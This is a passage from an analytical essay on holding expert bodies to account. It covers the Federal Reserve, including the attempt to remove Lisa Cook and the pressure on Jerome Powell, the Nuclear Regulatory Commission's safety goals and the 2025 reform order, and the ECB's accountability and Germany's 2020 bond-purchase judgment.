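Since April 2019, the law has given interest rate decisions to a committee with outside members, which works under a remit from the finance minister. This makes it hard to hold one person to account for a decision. A new Act in 2021 reorganised the Bank's governance. Inflation reached 7.3% in mid-2022, far above any rate Brash had to explain, but the government reappointed the Governor, Adrian Orr, a few months later. No Governor of New Zealand's central bank has lost the job for missing the inflation target.

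### American testimony without a trigger

Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but has set no numerical targets for them, so the Fed chose its 2% inflation target itself. A committee of 12 voting members sets interest rates. Seven are members of the Board of Governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for terms of up to 14 years, and five are heads of regional Federal Reserve Banks.

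The Federal Reserve's main duty to explain itself follows a fixed schedule. The Federal Reserve Act requires the chair to appear before the banking committees of Congress twice a year, around February and July, and the Board to submit a written report on monetary policy and the economic outlook. The hearings take place whatever the inflation rate, which avoids disputes over whether a trigger has been reached, but the chair need not give the cause of a miss or a date for ending it. A large miss also has no legal consequence. In May 2022, with inflation above 8%, the Senate confirmed Powell for a second term as chair by 80 votes to 19.

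Trump has complained that interest rates are too high, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint a missed inflation target would justify.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Cook joined the Fed's board in 2022, and her current term runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021 she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" less than 30 minutes later. On 25 August, Trump told her in *Letter to Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2025) that she was removed "effective immediately".

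No president had fired a Fed governor before. Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors have not charged her. Trump had said he would appoint only Fed officials who supported lower borrowing costs. Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Fortune (2025) that the stated cause looked like "a fig leaf" for his effort to lower those costs.

Cook sued and stayed in office under a court order. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four against lifting the order. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's reasons or, if they could, that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was sufficient cause. Cook had argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it counted, so private conduct before her appointment could never be a cause. The majority rejected both positions and called for a "substantial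 threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it bears on the governor's duties. Courts must mainly decide whether the cause shows unfitness or is an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement.

The majority ruled on the narrower ground that Cook had received no proper notice and no chance to respond, and did not apply this test to her mortgages. A governor is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline for replying. An exchange of documents would be enough. The majority added in a footnote that Trump could try again to remove her.

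In August the White House wrote to Cook again, renewing Trump's effort to fire her. The letter alleged "gross negligence" even if she had committed no felony, according to Michigan Public's *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed's Cook* (2026) reports that she had three weeks to answer. On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the case. The Supreme Court's opinion had mentioned a panel of the same name, which President Taft used before removing two customs officials.

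The committee first called Cook to the White House for 5 November. Her lawyers replied that she would be at meetings in Europe and could not come before the Fed's December meeting (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). The hearing is now set for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). On 17 November her lawyers said that she would not attend, and called the committee a façade for a decision already made. Its members are Trump's top economic adviser, Kevin Hassett; his choice for Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling; and Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The committee has warned Cook that it may count her absence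 against her.

In early December 2026, then, the law on Fed governors is roughly as follows:

- The president can remove a governor only for cause. The government concedes that a disagreement over policy is not one.
- The president must give notice and an opportunity to respond before deciding.
- Courts can review the cause, and can keep a governor in office during the case if the removal was probably unlawful.
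- No court has finally decided whether the allegations against Cook amount to cause.

A missed inflation target is hard to fit into this scheme. In the old cases on which the majority relied, courts compared cause to inefficiency or incompetence, so a president might be able to remove an incompetent governor. But the president would have to show that the miss resulted from incompetence rather than a different view of interest rates, and that one of the 12 voters was responsible for it. It is also unsettled whether a president could demote the chair to an ordinary governor, since the case concerned only board membership.

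### The pressure on Jerome Powell

In January 2026 Powell, then Fed chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment. He said the threat called into question whether the Fed could keep setting rates based on economic evidence, as *Federal investigation into Jerome Powell* recounts. The investigation concerned his brief testimony to Congress about an expensive renovation of the Fed's buildings. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case.

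The damage may outlast the case, because the testimony was part of how the Fed accounts for itself. If a stray answer about a building can lead to a grand jury investigation, a sensible chair will say less at the next hearing, including about inflation. Making false statements to Congress should still be a crime, but the timing and target of such an investigation matter. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Trump on this. By her account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told senators a day earlier that suing or investigating the next chair for failing to lower rates would be "up to the President".

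Powell's term as chair ended in the spring, and Kevin Warsh succeeded him. Former chairs normally leave the board, but Powell kept his seat as a governor, which denied Trump a vacancy to fill. In *Who really controls the Fed board?*, Williams (2026) thought Powell's decision to stay could lead to a power struggle of a kind the Fed had not seen in a generation.

The renovation became an issue again in the autumn, when a report found that the Fed had mismanaged it. The report also found that Powell had not broken the law, according to CNN, cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says Powell Should Be Forced to Resign from Fed* (2026). Trump said that Powell should "be forced to resign from the Board", and Heltman's *Trump says IG report means Powell must be 'forced to resign'* (2026) reports that he told the attorney general to investigate. On 4 October Hassett said it was time for Powell to go, according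 to Fox Business' *Trump economic advisor says 'it's time' for Powell to leave Fed* (2026). Five days later Trump set up the Cook committee, on which Hassett sits.

Removing governors has become less useful to Trump since Democrats won the Senate in November. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block replacements they consider too close to the administration. Trump could still fire a governor and leave the seat empty, so the Senate's opposition protects the majority on the board better than it protects any one member.

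### Other American agencies

On the day it protected Cook, the Supreme Court removed the same kind of protection from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping her did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court upheld the firing 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on to create agencies partly independent of the president. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be free to dismiss anyone exercising it on his behalf.

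The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules or deciding cases against companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the exposed agencies.

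The Fed issues binding rules for banks too, so its exemption needs a separate justification. The majority in Cook's case relied on history, because the country's first national banks were also free of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked how history could "support both a categorical rule and a carveout", as Talking Points Memo quotes her. Her question is fair. The exemption also looks narrow, because the majority said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Congress therefore cannot count on protecting another regulator from presidential control by moving it into the Fed.

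Congress can also restrain a president's control of an agency in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority of commissioners for important decisions. This would give members of the minority party a veto where the law reserves seats for them. Such rules can also stop an agency from acting at all, and a president who can fire the minority members could leave their seats empty.

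### What political pressure does to inflation

The most direct evidence on American presidents comes from *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), for which Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, used archival records to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 such contacts, while Bill Clinton had six.

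A meeting need not involve pressure, and presidents may call the Fed more often when the economy is already in trouble. Drechsel therefore started from a case where the motive is well documented. Before the 1972 election, Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for easier money. Drechsel included the contacts in a statistical model of how output, prices and interest rates move together, and constrained the model so that political pressure explained most of the burst of contacts in that period. He could then estimate the effects of similar pressure at other times.

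Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the American price level by more than 8% without raising output. A surprise rate cut would normally bring at least a temporary boom. He attributes the difference to expected inflation, which rises more under pressure than after an ordinary cut because people seem to conclude that the Fed has changed its priorities.

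The estimate depends heavily on one episode. In the same few years, Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold and imposed and lifted price controls, and then oil prices soared, so it is hard to isolate the effect of his pressure. I trust the direction of the estimated effect more than the 8% figure.

Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) used analysts' country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. About a tenth of the banks were reportedly under political pressure at any one time, nearly always to loosen policy. Pressure was associated with higher inflation, even where the law gave the bank strong independence, but it may not have caused the inflation, because badly run countries may have both. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2019), by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues, avoided that problem by comparing market prices just before and after Trump's tweets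 criticising the Fed. Traders lowered their forecasts of interest rates slightly after a typical tweet, and by about a tenth of a percentage point across all the tweets. They evidently thought the Fed might give way, though the price changes don't show that it did.

Dismissals are harder to interpret. Axel Dreher and colleagues (2008) studied central bank governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that they were more likely to lose their jobs when inflation was high, around elections, and during political instability. A country that changes governors often may therefore have high inflation because politicians interfere, or it may change governors because inflation is high.

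### Who decides whether a miss was bad luck

An invented example shows how unfair automatic dismissal would be. Suppose 90 of every 100 governors are competent and 10 are poor. Random shocks push inflation more than 1 percentage point from target in about 32% of years under a competent governor and 50% under a poor one. In one year, about 29 competent governors and 5 poor ones would miss the target. A law that dismissed every governor who missed would be wrong in about 29 of 34 cases.

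With a neutral reviewer who identifies the cause correctly 80% of the time, the government would dismiss about 4 poor governors and 6 competent but unlucky ones. This is a great improvement, but because most of those dismissed would still be competent, the government has reason to wait for repeated misses or clear evidence of carelessness. New Zealand's word "inadequate" allowed such caution.

The reviewer's neutrality matters more than the precise wording of the grounds for dismissal. If American law had allowed dismissal for inadequate performance, Trump could have cited above-target inflation to justify removing a governor he really wanted to remove for refusing to cut rates. A panel of his own advisers and appointees might well have agreed.

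If the law forbids dismissing central bankers over policy, a determined government looks for another reason. The complaints about Cook's mortgages and Powell's renovation have nothing to do with how either of them voted on interest rates, just as the complaint about James Coyne's pension had nothing to do with tight money in Canada. Salib and Skinner would expect this where ministers have no lawful way to overrule the bank. But an override might not have satisfied Trump, since he would have had to take responsibility for the resulting inflation.

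Personal misconduct must remain a ground for removal, because a central banker who commits fraud should not keep the job until 2038. The Supreme Court required a serious offence with some bearing on the office, which makes a pretext harder to find, but the majority left the first attempt at establishing the facts to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could write the causes and the hearing procedure into the Federal Reserve Act. Congress could also try to require findings from a panel that the president does not choose. A panel drawn from other agencies would be a poor choice after *Slaughter*, since the president could probably fire its members too.

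## Nuclear safety regulation, where the harm is too rare to count

A central bank gets a new inflation figure every month, so people arguing about a missed target at least agree on the number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, has no such figure, because its main job is to prevent accidents so rare that it could do the job badly for decades before one happened. It therefore watches for smaller signs of trouble. Since May 2025 President Trump has been changing the rules it works by, though no accident prompted the changes.

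### The safety goals of 1986

Congress never gave the NRC a numerical safety target. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety and leaves the regulator to decide what is adequate. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain its safety objectives better. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the seven years of drafts and workshops that followed.

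The NRC's commissioners adopted the final goals in August 1986, so the expert body set its own target, as the Federal Reserve did with 2% inflation. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
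- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Americans at the time had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident, so the first objective allows a risk of about 1 in 2 million. Nobody could detect a risk that small by counting deaths, so engineers have to calculate it from models of how a plant might fail.

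The NRC's staff also use a benchmark for the reactor itself, which is less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A trial version of the goals in 1983 included it, but the commissioners left it out in 1986. In a June 1990 memo, they endorsed it as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" but told staff not to impose it as a requirement. Travers (2000), then the NRC's senior staff official, described the goals in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* as "not limits, but something to strive to attain". A plant that does worse than the benchmark therefore breaks no rule, and the NRC does not have to explain the result to anyone.

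In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, proposed something closer to a trigger, pairing each goal with a higher limit that no plant could exceed. It returned to the idea in 1998. The NRC would act immediately if a plant was above the limit, weigh costs against benefits if it was between the limit and the goal, and leave it alone if it was below the goal. Travers replied that the rules on upgrading existing plants already had a similar structure, though they contain no numerical upper limit.

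### What ten clean years can show

The United States has 94 operating reactors, which together accumulate 940 reactor-years in a decade. If each has the same small chance r of core damage per year, independently of the others, the chance of no accident in n reactor-years is about

P = e^(−rn)

At the benchmark, r is 1 in 10,000 and rn is 0.094, so the chance of a clean decade is about 91%. If the true risk is ten times higher, rn is 0.94 and the chance is still about 39%.

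| Years without an accident | Chance if the benchmark is met | Chance if the risk is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |
| 32 | 74% | 5% |

If an observer starts out thinking the two levels of risk are equally likely, ten years without an accident should raise their confidence in the lower one only from 50% to 70%. Strong evidence against a tenfold risk takes about 32 years without an accident, far longer than any commissioner or president serves.

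An accident would be more informative, but it could still be bad luck. The chance of at least one accident in a decade is about 9% at the benchmark risk and 61% at ten times that risk.

Longer records give stronger evidence. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another such accident. If the accident rate were ten times the benchmark, the chance of going that long without one would be only about 1%. Starting the count just after an accident makes the record look somewhat better than it should. More importantly, an average over nearly half a century cannot show whether a rule adopted last year has made reactors more dangerous, or whether a new design is as safe as the old ones.

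### Near misses, inspections and reports to Congress

A core usually melts only if several safeguards fail together, and single failures are much more common. The NRC studies these near misses as accident precursors and estimates how likely each one was to end in core damage, given what had already gone wrong.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator fails 1 time in 50, and the crew would then restore power too late 1 time in 20, the chance of core damage was 1 in 1,000. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

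Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 event reports from plant operators in 2024. NRC analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24, which gave the agency cases to learn from in a year with no accidents. However, the estimates depend on the model's assumptions. The storm calculation assumes that the second generator fails independently of the first, but bad fuel or careless maintenance could disable both.

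Inspections can also trigger regulatory action, which gets stronger as the problems get more serious. The NRC rates each problem an inspector finds by how much it raises the risk of core damage. The most serious rating is for problems that add more than 1 in 10,000 a year, which alone exceeds the benchmark. The NRC then uses the findings and other performance measures to place each reactor in one of five categories, from routine inspection to a forced shutdown. For 2025, it put 90 of 95 reactors in the best category and five in the next, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The 95 include Palisades in Michigan, which has yet to restart. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category* (Davies, 2026) reported that the five would face extra inspection.

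These procedures make plant operators accountable to the NRC. The NRC in turn has an explanation duty to Congress under section 208 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It must report every "abnormal occurrence", meaning an unscheduled event that it judges significant for public health or safety. Each entry gives the date and place, the likely consequences, the cause and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. This content resembles that of a British open letter. A 1995 law cut the reports from four a year to one.

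The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal 2025 covers nine events. A draft of the report attributes seven of them to organisations licensed by states under agreements with the NRC. States do not license power reactors, so at least those seven did not happen at one. In most years the majority of abnormal occurrences are medical, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose of radiation.

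The duty is therefore a weak early warning of reactor accidents. It is also slow, since the fiscal year ended in September 2025 and the official notice of the report appeared the following June (Federal Register, 2026). NRC staff acknowledged delays in identifying some events and changed their screening to avoid further delays. The NRC also decides for itself which events qualify, whereas the Governor of the Bank of England cannot decide whether inflation was above 3%.

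### The hole at Davis-Besse

Near misses can reveal failures that don't appear in the accident record, as one did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001, inspectors at several American reactors found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to check for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring, and they agreed on mid-February 2002.

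In March, workers repairing a nozzle discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid, leaving a hole the size of an American football. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems.

NRC analysts later estimated that the condition of the Davis-Besse plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage within a year, 60 times the benchmark. Yet the NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had heavily influenced the decision to let the plant keep running.

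Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and in 2006 the company paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the regulator. The NRC also had to answer critical reports by its inspector general and Congress's auditors. These investigators could examine the NRC's judgement in detail because the failure had left physical evidence and a paper trail, even though nobody had been hurt.

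### The order of May 2025 and the removal of Christopher Hanson

Trump's complaint was that the NRC had been too cautious. On 23 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14300, published as the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It set a national aim of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and ordered the NRC to:

- decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and for continued operation of existing ones within a year, with caps on its hourly fees to enforce the deadlines
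- reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and the rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable"
- cut staff, and reduce its safety advisory committee to the legal minimum
- propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18

Three weeks later, on 13 June, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whom he had nominated in his first term. Hanson's term ran to 2029, and the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling has probably since voided that protection. Hanson said the White House had given no cause. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders work towards the same goals, which is a reason to remove someone who disagrees, whatever their safety record.

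In central banking terms, the order combines a new remit with a direction. It changes the NRC's goal by telling it to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. It also constrains the NRC's choice of instruments, since it specifies which radiation model to reconsider and how long to spend on an application. Unlike an order under section 19 of the Bank of England Act, it requires no emergency or vote and does not expire.

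### The rules up to December 2026

The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October 2026 (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Companies may now support an application with data from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already tested. A rule for faster licensing hearings followed on 30 October and is meant to resolve most disputes in about a year and the simplest in six months. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its safety advisory committee (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

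The NRC proposed larger changes over the summer. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) described a 553-page licensing rule that may be the most consequential in a generation. The most disputed proposal would drop the 50-year-old principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". McDermott (2026) explained in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the maximum doses would stay the same, but operators would no longer have a general duty to stay as far below them as is practical. Instead, they would have to take stricter precautions as doses approached the limit.

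The order's 18-month deadline passed on 23 November 2026 with the revision unfinished. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, had said in September that the work would continue "well into next year". The order attaches no consequence to missing the deadline, but the delay is easy to see, whereas a rise in accident risk might go unnoticed for decades. A regulator under pressure both to finish on time and to keep risk low will therefore find it easier to neglect the risk.

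### Whether the NRC was too cautious

The government argues that slow licensing also does harm. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. When a reactor isn't built, people get their electricity from another source, which may be more dangerous. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated, about what a large reactor produces in 15 months. The figure would be lower now, because modern coal plants are cleaner and gas is often the alternative, but the 1986 goals require this comparison with other ways of generating electricity.

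The government could also have cited the commissioners' 1990 memo, in which they noted that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives and that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". The NRC cannot miss its goals by being too strict, whereas Britain's inflation target can be missed in either direction. Congress moved towards correcting this in 2024, when it told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. How to trade safety against electricity is a question about goals, and the NRC had been deciding much of it itself.

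However, the order's figures do not show that licensing was the main obstacle. The two reactors that entered service, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their licences in 2012 and took more than a decade to build. Two more in South Carolina got licences the same year, and their owners abandoned them half-built in 2017. Trump also asserted in the order that the radiation model lacks a sound scientific basis, but a National Academies review in 2006 found the evidence consistent with the model.

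Critics object most to the loss of independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must submit changes in regulation to the White House for approval. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, put this criticism to Nieh, who rejected it, saying that the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

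The new rules offer some evidence for both sides. Trump had wanted reviews of government-tested designs to ignore risks that the other departments had already addressed. The final rule is milder and still requires applicants to show that they meet every NRC requirement and to identify any differences that could affect safety. But another rule limits the advisory committee's reviews largely to "truly novel or noteworthy" matters, a phrase taken from the order.

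The NRC also lost more than 500 employees in 2025, including senior technical experts, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Marlin, 2026), a post on a nuclear workers' forum. If the changes make reactors less safe, precursors and inspection findings should show it long before an accident does. But the order also requires the NRC to revise its inspection programme to "reduce unnecessary burdens", so a fall in findings could mean that plants are safer or that inspectors are inspecting less thoroughly.

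## Treaty bodies: the European Central Bank, chemical weapons inspections and health emergencies

An American president could change the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instructions by signing an order, but no single government can do that to an expert body that many states have created by treaty. The states have to act together and often disagree, so it matters a great deal what the treaty says will happen if they do nothing. The European Central Bank (ECB), the inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization (WHO) have very different rules for this.

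### How the European Central Bank explains itself

The ECB sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids it to take instructions from governments or EU institutions, and forbids them to try to influence it. The treaties make price stability its main objective but, as *Independence and accountability of the ECB* points out, do not set a numerical target. The ECB's Governing Council, which consists of its six-member Executive Board and the heads of the euro countries' central banks, chooses the target itself.

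Until July 2021 the Governing Council aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%". It then changed the target to a symmetric 2%. In Britain it was an elected minister, Gordon Brown, who made much the same change in 1997. The ECB (2025) has since confirmed the 2% target and expects to review its strategy again in 2030.

An expert body that sets its own target could redefine a miss as a success. The ECB's 2021 change to its target is a poor example, because inflation had mostly been too low for years and the new wording made low inflation harder to excuse. The weaker part of the target is its time limit. The ECB aims for 2% "over the medium term" without saying how long that is, so it is hard to prove at any given moment that it has missed.

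The ECB answers mainly to the European Parliament. The treaty requires an annual report and allows the Parliament's economic committee to hear the ECB's president. Most of the other arrangements grew up by custom, and the two institutions wrote them down in an exchange of letters in 2023. The ECB's *Accountability* lists the main ones:

- The president attends a public hearing of the economic committee every quarter.
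- Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) may send the president written questions, and both institutions publish the replies.
- Board members attend extra hearings on particular subjects, at the Parliament's request or their own.

The Parliament also passes a resolution each year on the annual report. Since 2016 the ECB has published a written response to it.

None of this depends on the inflation rate, but MEPs do react to inflation. Dreher, Hernborg and colleagues (2024), in *The ECB’s accountability to the European Parliament 2019-2024*, used a language model to sort the questions in transcripts of 100 quarterly hearings held since 1999. The share of questions about monetary policy peaked at around 40% in June 2022, as inflation surged and the ECB prepared to raise rates. MEPs also asked more about the economy when inflation was high. From June 2022, they could ask a follow-up question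 in the first round of a hearing. Before then, a president who gave an evasive answer could expect the next MEP to change the subject.

The researchers work for the ECB, and they counted questions without judging the answers. Their figures show that MEPs notice a missed target, but not whether the ECB explains it well or changes anything as a result.

The latest hearing was on 30 November 2026. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, told MEPs that euro-area inflation had risen from 3.8% in September to 4% in October, mainly because of energy prices, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Lagarde says euro zone inflation rose to 4% in October* (2026). Unlike the Governor of the Bank of England when writing an open letter, she did not have to cover a set list of points.

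MEPs cannot impose a penalty either. They give an opinion on each candidate for the Executive Board, but the national leaders appoint the members. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a board member early, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and only if the ECB's Governing Council or Executive Board asks it to.

### Why an override needs every member state

Governments can take part in the ECB's discussions through the minister who chairs the council of EU finance ministers, who may attend Governing Council meetings and propose a motion but has no vote. The member states would have to change the treaties before they could give the ECB an order. *Accountability of the European Central Bank* (2018) explains that this normally takes a conference of governments and ratification by every EU member state (now 27), including those that do not use the euro. A shorter procedure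 exists for some parts of the treaties, but it also needs every state's agreement.

Unanimity is hard to reach even when each state is likely to agree. If each of the 27 states had a 95% chance of ratifying a change, independently of the others, all of them would ratify it only about 25% of the time. At 99% each, the figure would be about 76%. In practice, governments do not decide independently, and they would not sign a text they expected their parliaments to reject, but one parliament can still block a change that the other 26 states accept.

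The states had good reasons to make an override this hard. A government with large debts gains from low interest rates, while savers in another country may lose. If a majority of governments could direct the ECB, the countries that gain might outvote those that lose. The euro area also has no finance minister who could sign a directive and take the blame for it, as a minister would in Canada.

The drawback is that treaty protection also makes a badly written mandate hard to repair. In Britain, ministers can correct the target by publishing a letter. The ECB can correct its own target because the treaties do not define price stability as a number, which partly makes up for the rigidity of the rest of the mandate. But if the public wanted jobs to count as much as prices, the ECB could not lawfully make that change, and a single national parliament could block the others from making it.

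### The German judgment of May 2020

In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found another way to put pressure on the ECB. The court cannot give orders to the ECB, but it can to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which carries out part of the ECB's policy.

The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme, which the ECB launched in March 2015 to raise inflation towards its target. Under the programme, the ECB and the national central banks had bought nearly €2.1 trillion of government bonds by November 2019. More than 1,700 people joined complaints that the ECB had exceeded its powers. The German judges asked for the view of the EU's Court of Justice, which found the programme lawful in December 2018.

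On 5 May 2020 the German judges disagreed, by seven votes to one according to Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court questions proportionality of quantitative easing*. They objected on grounds of proportionality, the principle that an EU measure must not go further than its aim justifies. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the ECB had said that inflation was too low and that no milder measures were available. But it had not shown that it had weighed the benefits against side effects such as losses for savers, cheaper borrowing for governments and the survival of companies that would otherwise have failed.

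The judges said that nobody could tell whether these side effects were too large without the ECB's reasoning, and that the Court of Justice had been wrong to approve the programme without looking at them. In effect, they imposed an explanation duty. The Bundesbank would have to leave the programme after at most three months, and plan the sale of the bonds it had already bought, unless the Governing Council adopted a new decision showing that the programme was proportionate. The German government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to press the ECB for a proportionality assessment.

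The threat was serious because the Bundesbank is the largest national central bank in the euro area, and its withdrawal would have left a large gap in the programme's purchases. The judges excluded the ECB's separate pandemic purchases from their ruling, but investors could easily imagine a second case about them.

The ECB could not simply obey, because that would have invited courts in every other member state to make demands of their own. On the day of the judgment it issued a statement, ECB (2020), which took note of the ruling and recalled that the Court of Justice had already approved the programme. At a press conference on 4 June, Lagarde said three times, in identical scripted words, that the ECB was subject only to the Court of Justice, as OMFIF's *Theatre, but no drama, over ECB easing* (2020) reported. Meanwhile, the ECB and the German authorities were producing the explanation:

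1. On 3 and 4 June the Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its bond purchases at a regular meeting, and decided to continue them.
2. On 24 June it agreed to a request from the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, to let the German government see internal papers. The next day it published its account of the June meeting.
3. On 26 June the Bundesbank gave the papers to the finance ministry, which sent them on to the Bundestag. They included eight documents marked as confidential.
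4. On 2 July the Bundestag resolved, by a broad majority, that the ECB had met the judges' requirements. The far-right AfD voted against and the Left party abstained.

The Bundesbank's place in the programme was therefore secure about a month before the deadline. Lagarde (2020) wrote to an MEP that the judgment was addressed to the German government and parliament, and that the ECB had released the papers out of "sincere cooperation", a duty that EU institutions and member states owe each other. The two June decisions that counted as the "new decision" set how many bonds the ECB would buy and how long it would reinvest the proceeds. Neither mentions proportionality, and the reasoning appears only in the published account and the internal papers. The ECB could therefore maintain that it had taken an ordinary monetary decision, while the Bundestag could maintain that it was the decision the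 judges had asked for.

It is less clear that anybody checked the explanation properly. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) records that the finance ministry found it sufficient on the day the papers arrived. Four members of the Bundestag complained that the papers were in English, were partly secret and did not meet the judges' demand. Yves Mersch, then on the ECB's Executive Board, noted that the German authorities had themselves argued in court that the programme was proportionate (Mersch (2020), in *In the spirit of European cooperation*). He meant this as reassurance, but it also means that those assessing the explanation had already taken the ECB's side.

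Some of the complainants went back to the court and asked to see the secret papers, but the judges refused in April 2021. They held that they could not use an enforcement order to review steps taken after their judgment, and that the government and Bundestag had wide discretion over how to carry out the judgment, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021). The court therefore never ruled on whether the explanation it had demanded was good enough.

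The judgment may still have done some good, although the bond purchases continued as before. It brought internal papers to a national parliament, and the ECB's 2025 strategy makes the choice of policy instruments subject to "a comprehensive proportionality assessment". But Lagarde said the ECB had always weighed side effects, and she had told MEPs about a "cost-benefit analysis" in September 2019, eight months before the judgment.

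### The Commission's case against Germany

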